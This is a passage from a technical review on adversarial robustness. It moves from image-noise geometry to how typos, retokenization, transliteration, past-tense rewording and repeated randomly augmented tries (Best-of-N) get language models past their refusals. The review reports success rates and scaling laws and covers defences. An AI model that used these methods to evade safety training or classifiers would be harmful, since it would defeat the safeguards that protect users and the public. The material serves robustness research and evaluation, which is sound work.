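Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction, to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent bell-curve value with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Only the component along w can carry the image across a flat boundary, and that component is also a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds ρ. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, this gives

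$$\mu=\Phi(-\rho/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, while the noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 5.5. The classifier gets 99 per cent of the noisy images right, yet an attacker can cause an error with a change 24 times shorter than the typical noise.

Doubling the attacker's distance to 0.47 would require cutting the error rate in noise about 6,000-fold, to about 1.6 in a million. A tester would then need about 600,000 noisy copies of an image to expect to see one error.

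Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is a poor way to detect adversarial weakness, while Ford and colleagues treat errors on noisy inputs as a sign of it. The two results are compatible because the papers scale noise differently. Sutton and colleagues keep the noise within a fixed multiple of ρ as the dimension d grows, and failures become too rare to find. Ford and colleagues fix σ, so the length of the noise grows with √d and it keeps producing some failures.

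The formula for ρ assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the boundary's shape, but it bounds a different distance. If noise around an image x causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then the median distance from a *noisy copy* of x to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when the boundary is flat. It does not limit the distance from x itself.

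A clean image can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are. Suppose that, in 3,072 dimensions with noise of σ = 0.1, a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Nearly all noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the clean image, and about 1 per cent lie beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is then only about 0.16 from an error, inside the limit of 0.23, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. The inequality proves that noisy images have errors nearby, but experiments are needed to find out whether clean images do too.

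Ford and colleagues measured both distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily, some trained on noise and one trained adversarially. For each clean image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. For noisy copies, the distances were already close to the maximum the inequality allows, so increasing them further would require reducing the error rate in noise.

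Noise training and adversarial training each improved noise tolerance and increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. Several published defences that later attacks had broken also failed to improve noise tolerance, so testing with noise was an easy way to expose them.

The link weakens for other kinds of corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 86 per cent with ordinary training, 55 per cent with adversarial training and 19 per cent with training on light noise. The link can also fail for Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but scored 78 per cent on noisy images, while an ordinary one scored 97 per cent. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each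 pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### Adversarial errors far from ordinary mistakes

If adversarial examples were ordinary mistakes that happen to lie nearby, they should cluster around inputs that are hard to classify. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested this with computer-drawn curves, where the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program can compute the right answer for any curve and estimate the smallest change to the curve that would change the answer.

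A network trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75 per cent of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with 53 per cent of them within the smallest distance tested from the point where the true answer changes, compared with 6 per cent of drawings in general. An attack that changed the pixels, with perturbations of length 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86 per cent and worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones. When the attacker could change only the shape of the curve, so that the result was always a genuine drawing, accuracy stayed at 94.8 per cent or above. Most of the damage therefore came from images that the drawing program would never produce.

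This evidence counts against the idea that a model with few ordinary mistakes has few adversarial ones. It does not refute Ford and colleagues, whose prediction is based on mistakes on noisy inputs. Training on noise here raised accuracy under the same attack from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Sutton and colleagues found that even heavy noise in training barely reduced vulnerability and lowered accuracy a lot. The amount of clean data probably explains part of the difference, and few real tasks offer 66 million correctly labelled examples. Dimension also matters, since accuracy after noise training fell to 88.5 per cent when Kindermans and Staats quadrupled the number of pixels and doubled the attack's length to match.

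### What changes for text

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so it can't move a tiny distance in an arbitrary direction. The smallest possible change replaces, adds or removes one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million variants that differ in one token and about 12 trillion that differ in two. Gradients only approximately predict which swap will do the most damage, so the attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* uses them to shortlist 50 replacements for each position and then tries them all.

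A theorem similar to the Gaussian one holds for discrete inputs. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that if an input has n independent parts and a classifier fails at some constant rate, such as 1 in 100, an adversary can make it fail on most inputs by changing on the order of √n parts. For 10,000 parts, that is on the order of 100, or about 1 per cent. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real prompts, because their letters and words depend strongly on one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes geometric results of this kind as a warning but says they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

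Gaussian noise is isotropic (it favours no direction), but ordinary edits to text are not. In GPT-2, replacing 5 per cent of characters with neighbouring keys changed the generated text about four times as much as replacing 5 per cent of words with synonyms. Part of this difference arises because typos were counted per character and synonyms per word, and errors in 5 per cent of characters affect nearly a quarter of five-letter words. Typos can also break a familiar word into different tokens, so a change that looks minor to a reader may be large for the model.

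The geometry of random directions applies more directly inside the model, where each token becomes a list of continuous numbers called activations. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small model with 2,560 activations per token at each layer. They computed the average difference in activations between requests the model should decline and requests it should answer. Adding that direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no effect. The √d argument would suggest this result, because in 2,560 dimensions a random direction typically has only about 2 per cent of its length along any fixed direction.

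Other experiments also found that the direction in which a model's activations move matters more than the distance. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied cases where rewriting a prompt had led a model to a wrong answer. Pushing the activations back towards their values on the original prompt repaired 16 of 37 failures, while none of 148 random pushes worked. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that small changes to the end of a prompt could greatly affect how harmful a model's answers were, and that the distance its activations moved did not reliably predict the effect. Developers can train a model on random or adversarial changes to its activations, but users can produce only the activations that result from a prompt.

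Meaning also limits what can count as a small change. A tight limit on the length of a perturbation keeps a photograph's correct label the same, but a limit on the number of edited tokens may not keep a prompt's correct response the same. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and can reverse a request. A token limit also excludes the translated requests that Hu and colleagues warn about, which change nearly every token but keep the meaning.

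## How typos and informal writing change refusals

Researchers use the word "noise" for very different changes to a prompt. These include real users' accidental mistakes, random characters that a program inserts to imitate those mistakes, and whole requests rewritten in another script or tense, which are still normal writing. The request stays recognisable in each case, but the effect on refusals differs a lot.

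Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call misspellings natural if they come from real text, synthetic if an algorithm produces them, and hybrid if a program inserts them from a list of errors people have really made. The categories overlap, since a person could make almost any error that a program generates. Some people also misspell on purpose, to stress a word or to get past a spam filter, so the same misspelling can be ordinary noise or part of an attack, depending on who wrote it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses "input sequence variations" to mean prompt injections, triggers hidden in training data and attacks on agents, all of which are deliberate.

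### How a rewritten request escapes safety training

Refusal training uses far less varied text than the training that teaches a model to understand language. A model can therefore understand a rewritten request but fail to refuse it, a problem known as mismatched generalisation.

Tokenisation is one cause. A tokeniser always splits a given text in the same standard way, but other splits, usually into shorter tokens, spell out the same characters. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, fed these other splits directly to models, changing the tokens but not the text. With standard tokens, the open model OLMo-2-7B gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests. When the researchers searched for the most damaging splits, the model answered 40 per cent of the requests.

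They also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It detected every harmful prompt with standard tokens, 60 per cent with random splits and 32 per cent with the splits found by the search. Another classifier, which identified the request's topic, lost no more accuracy with those splits than with random ones. The activations apparently still encoded the topic while the signal linked to refusal faded. Adding that signal back to the activations restored refusals.

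The effect varies widely from one split to another. Wolf and colleagues split single tokens at 526 places in ordinary sentences and measured the probability the model gave to a set continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10 per cent, but 39 per cent of splits raised it, and the worst one cut it by a factor of 56.

Typos change the characters as well as the tokens. When the researchers replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 AdvBench requests, harmful answers rose from none to 19.5 per cent. Most AdvBench requests are one short sentence, so eight wrong characters is more noise than most users would produce. The rate of harmful answers also started at zero, so noise could not have lowered it.

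Unusual tokens are unlikely to explain why changing a request's tense gets past refusals, because the change replaces only a few tokens and leaves a fluent sentence, whereas a change of script replaces nearly every token.

### Typos flip refusals both ways

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how typos change the responses of three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). They made two noisy versions of each of 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts. The light version had about three small edits, such as a neighbouring-key typo, a stray capital or a changed full stop. The heavy version had a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each model's responses to the noisy prompts with its response to the clean original.

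The judge declined to assess one harmful prompt, which left 49. With three models and two noise levels, that gave 294 pairs. The decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 pairs (9 per cent), 12 towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70 per cent of the time, so there is no sign of a drift towards compliance.

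The flips towards compliance came mostly from the heavy-noise version. David and colleagues report flip rates for that version of 20 per cent for Llama, 16 for Gemma and 8 for Qwen, or about 22 flips in total. The whole experiment had only 15 flips towards compliance, so the rates probably count both directions. If so, at least seven of the 22 were new refusals, and light noise caused only about five flips in 147 pairs.

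Typos changed the content of responses more often than they changed the decision to refuse. For harmful prompts with light noise, the judge rated the two responses as substantively the same in 82 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. With heavy noise, the range was 63 to 76 per cent. The judge found that the model still understood the request in 95 per cent of all pairs, including those with harmless prompts.

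These are small numbers. The 27 flips come from only 49 different requests, and one borderline request could account for several of them. All the labels come from a single judge model. "Compliance" can also be mild: in one case that David and colleagues describe, Llama first declined and then offered general information. They chose the errors as a stress test and don't claim that the mixture matches what users type. (The same typos also made it harder for classifiers that monitor a model's activations to spot malicious prompts.)

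Light typos seem to occasionally change a model's response to a borderline request, from refusal to compliance or the reverse. That is tolerable for a single message, but less tolerable if an attacker can send the same request many times with different typos.

### Misspelled Polish and safety classifiers

Many developers also run a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and noise can affect this too. *PL-Guard*, a benchmark by Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), contains 900 Polish texts, 200 of them safe and 50 in each of 14 categories of harm. Most are responses from language models. The researchers also made a noisy copy of each text with between 1 and 20 random changes, including keyboard typos, altered diacritics and the errors that software makes when it reads scanned pages. Because the changes were made without feedback from any classifier,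 this version tests synthetic noise, although the researchers call it adversarial.

The classifiers were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harm and false alarms. A classifier that labelled every text unsafe would score about 0.44.

| Classifier | Clean text | Noisy text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HerBERT (small Polish model), 6,487 hand-labelled examples | 0.927 | 0.913 |
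| HerBERT, about 143,500 more examples, mostly translated | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no extra training | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted without examples | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted without examples | 0.690 | 0.703 |

Scores on clean text are a poor predictor of scores on noisy text. The extra training data slightly raised HerBERT's score on clean text but clearly lowered it on noisy text. GPT-4.1 scored much higher than GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, on clean text but much lower on noisy text. The scores don't show whether the noise made the classifiers miss harmful text or flag harmless text, and a classifier mislabeling a text differs from a model answering a harmful request.

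### Rewriting a request in another script

People often write Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters online, so a change of script can be natural. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested its effect on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The study used the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms: Arabic script and Arabizi (informal Arabic in Latin letters), Hindi script and ITRANS (a fixed system for spelling Hindi in Latin letters), and standard English and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). A judge model sorted the 12,000 responses into refusals, on-topic answers, off-topic answers, and unusable text.

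Refusals fell sharply in every pair. These are averages over the ten models, in per cent:

| Change | Refused, original | Refused, rewritten | Off topic, rewritten | On topic, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic to Arabizi | 93.2 | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 |
| Hindi script to ITRANS | 92.5 | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 |
| English to Leetspeak | 98.0 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 per cent of the requests in Arabic and 11.5 per cent in Arabizi. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, had the smallest drop, from 97 to 74 per cent. All of these drops are far larger than any drop from light typos.

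But when the models stopped refusing, they mostly produced irrelevant text. From Arabic to Arabizi, refusals fell by 68 percentage points and off-topic responses rose by 63, while on-topic responses hardly changed. A separate judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1 per cent of all 12,000 responses, and in at most 4.5 per cent for any combination of model and rewritten script. The responses stopped after 96 tokens, which could have cut off some harmful answers, but a smaller test with 256 tokens found such content in no more than 4 per cent.

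Bin Safi tested whether refusals changed because the models didn't understand the rewritten text. The test didn't let the models answer the requests, so refusals couldn't affect the result. Each model saw a rewritten request and had to pick its meaning from four options, chosen to be as similar as possible. The correct option appeared in each position in turn, because small models tend to favour a particular letter. In the 12 combinations of model and script where the model could handle the format, it identified the meaning more often than it either refused or answered the request, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5 per cent of Arabizi requests but refused only about 5 per cent.

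Choosing from a list is easier than working out the meaning unaided. When the options were in English, so that models couldn't match Arabic or Hindi sounds to the Latin spelling, they still chose correctly 47 to 75.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. In another experiment, five models converted the request back into its original form and then answered the converted version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for ITRANS requests rose from 34 to 86 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the same requests in Hindi script.

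These results support Bin Safi's conclusion that many models can recover a request's meaning but don't act on it. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, which chose the right meaning for only 42 per cent of Arabizi requests, so failure to understand probably explains much of its fall in refusals.

A model that understands rewritten text better might be more dangerous, because it could answer the request instead of going off topic. Gemma-3-27B gave on-topic answers to 14 per cent of Arabizi requests and usable harmful content for 4 per cent, the highest Arabizi rates of the ten models. Bin Safi didn't test any leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether they would refuse more or answer more.

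Judging is also harder in these scripts. Two judge models agreed in 95 per cent of Arabic cases on whether a response had engaged with the request at all, but in only about 76 per cent of Arabizi and ITRANS cases.

A crude judge can count this kind of confusion as a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little training data and sent them to three open models. The attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7 per cent of the time when the judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

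*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, warns that a system may give few unsafe answers to encoded prompts because it failed to decode them rather than because it refused them.

### Asking in the past tense

A much smaller change, rewording requests in the past tense, got past many refusals in the leading models of 2024. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, with up to 20 rewordings of each. A request counted as answered if any of the 20 attempts succeeded. The success rate rose from 1 per cent for the direct requests to 88 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 0 to 53 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

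Some of that comes from the repeated attempts, but a single rewording succeeded against GPT-4o 57 per cent of the time. The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61 per cent against GPT-4o and 5 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 20 attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples may have contained more requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. The second explanation is plausible, since many questions about how people once did something are genuinely about history. Changing the tense therefore alters the apparent purpose of a request, unlike adding a typo.

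They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these made up 5 per cent of the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74 per cent to zero. The model had learned to refuse past-tense requests it hadn't been trained on, which fits the idea that the original training data had a gap. It also refused 22 per cent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 per cent.

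The size of the original effect depends on which model judges the responses. GPT-4 was the judge for the 88 per cent figure for GPT-4o, and when Llama-3 70B judged the same attack, the figure was 65 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 53 per cent with GPT-4 and 25 per cent with Llama-3 70B. *JailMeter* (2026) later tested the study's judging method on human-labelled responses to several kinds of attack. Only 40 per cent of the responses that the method marked as successful were successes by the human labels, and the method identified 75 per cent of the actual successes. The test used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge and required a complete answer to the harmful request, so its results can't be used to correct the 2024 figures directly, but they suggest that those figures are too high.

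Later models still have the weakness. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested past-tense rewording as a baseline on 11 models, using a different set of 100 harmful requests. The success rate averaged 57 per cent. It was 45 per cent for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, and 61 per cent for the older GPT-4o, but the reasoning model o3 did no better than GPT-4o. The judge, GPT-4, counted an attack as successful if the response contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, which again tends to raise the figures. None of the 11 models is newer than 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond.

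## How repeated random changes become an attack

An attacker can use random typos without knowing anything about the target model. They send a harmful request with random changes, check the answer, and send it again with new changes until one attempt works. Each message may look like natural input noise, but the attacker keeps only the most harmful reply. Their success rate therefore lies between average-case and worst-case risk, and it approaches the worst case as they make more attempts.

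### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both kinds of risk on one scale. Their measure for a single input is the q-norm of the loss ℓ(δ) over random perturbations δ drawn from a distribution r:

$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1, this is the ordinary average. Raising the losses to a higher power gives the largest ones more weight, and as q grows without limit, the measure approaches the largest loss that r can produce.

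If the loss is either 0 or 1, and a share p of perturbations cause a failure, the q-norm of the loss is p^(1/q). For a harmful request with 10,000 variants, 10 of which cause a failure, the q-norm is 0.001 at q = 1, 0.5 at q = 10 and 0.93 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues applied the measure to image classifiers, using a loss that can take any positive value. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on random noise had a lower loss than an adversarially trained one at q = 10 (0.55 against 0.73), but a higher loss at q = 100 (1.49 against 0.74). The better training method therefore depends on how much weight the measure gives to rare failures.

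Random sampling gives poor estimates when q is large, because it rarely finds the few perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead start from random perturbations and gradually move towards those with higher losses. For an ordinarily trained network at q = 1,000, their estimate was 4.99, while random sampling with about the same number of steps gave 1.22. A direct attack reached 18.1, so even the estimate at q = 1,000 was far below the worst case.

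It is hard to say what a given value of q means in practice. Robey and colleagues use a tolerance ρ instead, which is the share of perturbations that may fail before an input counts as a failure:

$$R_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{\delta\sim r}[f(x+\delta)\ne y]>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.01, a classifier passes on an image if it is right on at least 99 per cent of the perturbations. Robey and colleagues call this probabilistic robustness. In a simplified problem with two bell-curve classes, they proved that the extra error this requirement causes shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero. If ρ is exactly zero, the extra error doesn't shrink, so most of the extra error from worst-case robustness in that problem comes from requiring the classifier to be right on the last small fraction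 of perturbations.

Training can't easily minimise this count because it jumps between 0 and 1, so Robey and colleagues minimise a tail average instead. For each image, they draw random perturbations, find the threshold that only a share ρ of the losses exceed, and adjust the network to reduce the average of the losses above it. With ρ = 1, this is ordinary noise training. With a smaller ρ, training concentrates on the worst of the random draws, but it never uses gradients to search for a perturbation.

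These are their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent of test images, for changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 to each colour value:

| Training | Right on the original | Right on random perturbations | Right on at least 99% of perturbations | Right under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
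| Tail average | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

Tail-average training beat every other method tested at the 99 per cent standard by almost 6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the original images, but it gave no protection against an attack.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each try at a harmful request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

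$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If p, the chance that a single try produces a harmful answer, is 0.6 per cent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 45 per cent after 100 tries and 99.8 per cent after 1,000. After 10,000 tries, the chance that the model has refused every time is below 10⁻²⁶. A model that just meets the 99 per cent standard on a request, failing on 1 per cent of random perturbations, would give a harmful answer within 100 tries 63 per cent of the time.

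The formula also gives the expected worst loss among N random perturbations when each loss is 0 or 1. This is the average-case risk when N = 1, and as N grows it approaches 1 for any request with at least one dangerous variant that random perturbation can produce. The number of tries therefore has the same role as q, and developers can count or limit it.

### Two experiments from 2024

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested how much 25 random changes per prompt would help an unskilled attacker. They sent 450 harmful prompts to open models of the time, and either changed 5 per cent of the characters at random or inserted a random string of about that many characters. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an unaltered prompt always produced the same answer.

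On the safety-trained models Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, the augmentations raised the success rate by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points. Changing characters throughout the prompt worked better than inserting a string, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Larger models tended to be safer, though not consistently, and compressing a model's weights to 4 bits often made it less safe.

Much of this gain may come from having 25 chances instead of one. When Vega and colleagues sampled the models' tokens at random, so that the unaltered prompt also got 25 different answers, adding augmentations usually lowered the success rate. Deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

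Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took the same idea much further in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times, each time randomly scrambling letters within words, changing capitalisation and altering individual characters. They checked by hand every response that the automated judge had flagged, and counted a partial answer as a success if it gave relevant information.

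When Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 requests once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, gave a harmful answer to one of them (0.6 per cent). When they repeatedly sent randomly changed versions, it gave a harmful answer to 41 per cent of the requests within 100 tries and to 78 per cent within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89 per cent after 10,000 tries, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 50 per cent.

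As a control, they sent the unaltered requests 500 times each, with random token sampling. With random changes added, 500 tries gave success rates of 68 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times the control), 56 per cent on GPT-4o (22 times) and 24 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.5 times). Repetition alone therefore raised Claude's rate from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent, and the random changes accounted for the rest of the increase.

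Later results on a small open model show a similar split. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 52 of the requests when the wording stayed the same, 69 when it was paraphrased each time, and 89 with random character changes.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that augmentation works by adding variety to the model's outputs. But if the attacker draws a new augmentation for each try, variety alone can't raise the success rate. The chance of success on a given request then depends only on p averaged over all the augmentations, so the random changes must have raised that average for requests the model almost always refuses in plain form. A few very effective variants would be enough to raise it.

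The results of reusing successful prompts fit this explanation. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20 per cent of the time across text, images and audio. For text alone the average was 30 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable jailbreaks. However, the search seems to find prompts that, though unreliable, are much more dangerous than average. If every variant were equally dangerous, a successful prompt would work again no more often than a new one, which for a request that took hundreds of tries would be well under 1 per cent of the time.

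### Why some requests hold out

It is a coincidence that the 0.6 per cent for a single plain request comes close to predicting the Best-of-N result after 100 tries, where the formula gives 45 per cent and the measured figure was 41. The 0.6 per cent is the share of requests that Claude answered, not each request's chance of success, and it comes from unaltered text. If every request had a p of 0.6 per cent, practically all would have succeeded within 10,000 tries, but 22 per cent did not.

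The formula applies to one request at a time, and p differs between requests. Averaging over them gives the general expression in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026):

$$\text{success after }N\text{ tries}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

For a given average success rate p, differences in difficulty between requests can only lower the share that succeed at least once. The easy requests succeed early, and further tries at them don't raise that share. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.28 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' tries with character noise succeeded. If all requests were equally hard, 99 per cent of them would have succeeded at least once in 100 tries, but only 62 per cent did.

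Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log S=aN^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ by model. When S is near 1, −log S is almost equal to the share of requests for which no try has succeeded. In a power law, each tenfold increase in tries reduces −log S by the same factor. Claude's success rates of 41 and 78 per cent correspond to a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase roughly halves −log S. If that trend continued, an attacker would need around a billion tries per request to reach 99 per cent.

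For any single request, the chance that all N tries fail falls exponentially with N, much faster than the power law seen in the average across requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After N tries, most of the requests that have never succeeded are those whose chance of success per try, p, is below about 1/N, so the average depends on how many requests have very small p. They proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

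This also explains an exception in the Best-of-N data. Attack success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the budget, with no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the values of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still holding out is then approximately

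$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, a single try succeeds 9 per cent of the time on average. About 26 per cent of requests hold out after 100 tries, 11 per cent after 1,000 and 4 per cent after 10,000. If every request had a p of 9 per cent, fewer than one in 10,000 would hold out after 100 tries.

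Testers can use the model to estimate how often an attack with many tries will succeed from the results of one with few. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random augmentation did worse than another method, ADV-LLM, on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. A benchmark that allows one try per request would therefore underestimate random noise as an attack.

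### Is it really a power law?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not constant. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after 100 to 1,000 tries. Making ten times as many tries reduces the number of holdouts by a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and a hundredfold at an exponent of 2.

Biroli explains this with a different distribution of p across requests. If log p follows a bell curve, there are fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution implies, so the attack speeds up as N grows. Biroli fitted both distributions to results from 100 augmentations and used them to predict the share of holdouts at up to 10,000. On both Qwen models tested, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 with the bell curve and 1.7 to 1.9 with the beta distribution.

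Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually changes to a faster, exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. With 400 prompts, nearly all the remaining risk eventually comes from the single hardest one, and the risk from any single prompt always declines exponentially. The switch came later with a larger set, as expected if small test sets are the cause.

Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, not to the typed text, and Biroli chose the amount of noise so that 1 to 5 per cent of tries would succeed. The main judge was also poor, since a human check found that only 14 per cent of the responses it flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for a stricter judge. With the stricter judge's labels, the bell-curve model still predicted better, so the evidence for the shape of the curve is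 stronger than the evidence for any absolute success rate.

The original data show signs of the same acceleration. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts from 1,000 to 10,000 tries were off by 4.4 points on average for text, but they consistently underestimated success on the models that were easiest to break. A power law looks adequate for extending a test about tenfold. Relying on it for the billion tries calculated above is riskier, because the attacker needs far fewer tries if the exponent rises.

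Judge errors also build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer has a 63 per cent chance of counting as a success after 1,000 tries. This is why Hughes and colleagues checked flagged responses by hand, and why Vega and colleagues counted a success only when more than a set share of the 25 responses were flagged.

### Whether the tries are really different

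All of this assumes that each try is a new attempt, which Zhang and colleagues found was false in part of their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the model to choose the most probable token every time. The 100 tries differed only because of tiny numerical variations in how the hardware processed them. Every stored response was genuine, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

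They repeated the experiment with random token choice. As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. In their corrected experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a working filter returns the same refusal each time.

The success rate of a single try can be a poor guide to how many requests succeed after repeated tries, as two defences on Gemma-2-9B show. SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it, in the same reply, stopped 99.8 per cent of individual tries but still let through a harmful answer to 12 of 100 requests within 100 tries. A separate classifier that screened each prompt stopped only 95.6 per cent of tries, yet just 10 requests succeeded. The classifier failed more often, but its failures were concentrated on fewer requests.

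SAGE also gives the attacker an extra source of randomness, because the model writes its safety assessment as part of the reply and each try produces a new one. When Zhang and colleagues turned off random token choice, the number of requests that got past SAGE fell from 12 to 0, while the number that got past the classifier fell only from 10 to 9. With no defence, the number of successful requests fell from 97 to 74. The researchers recommend that developers screen requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. They did not measure how often any of these defences refused harmless requests.

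### What an attack costs

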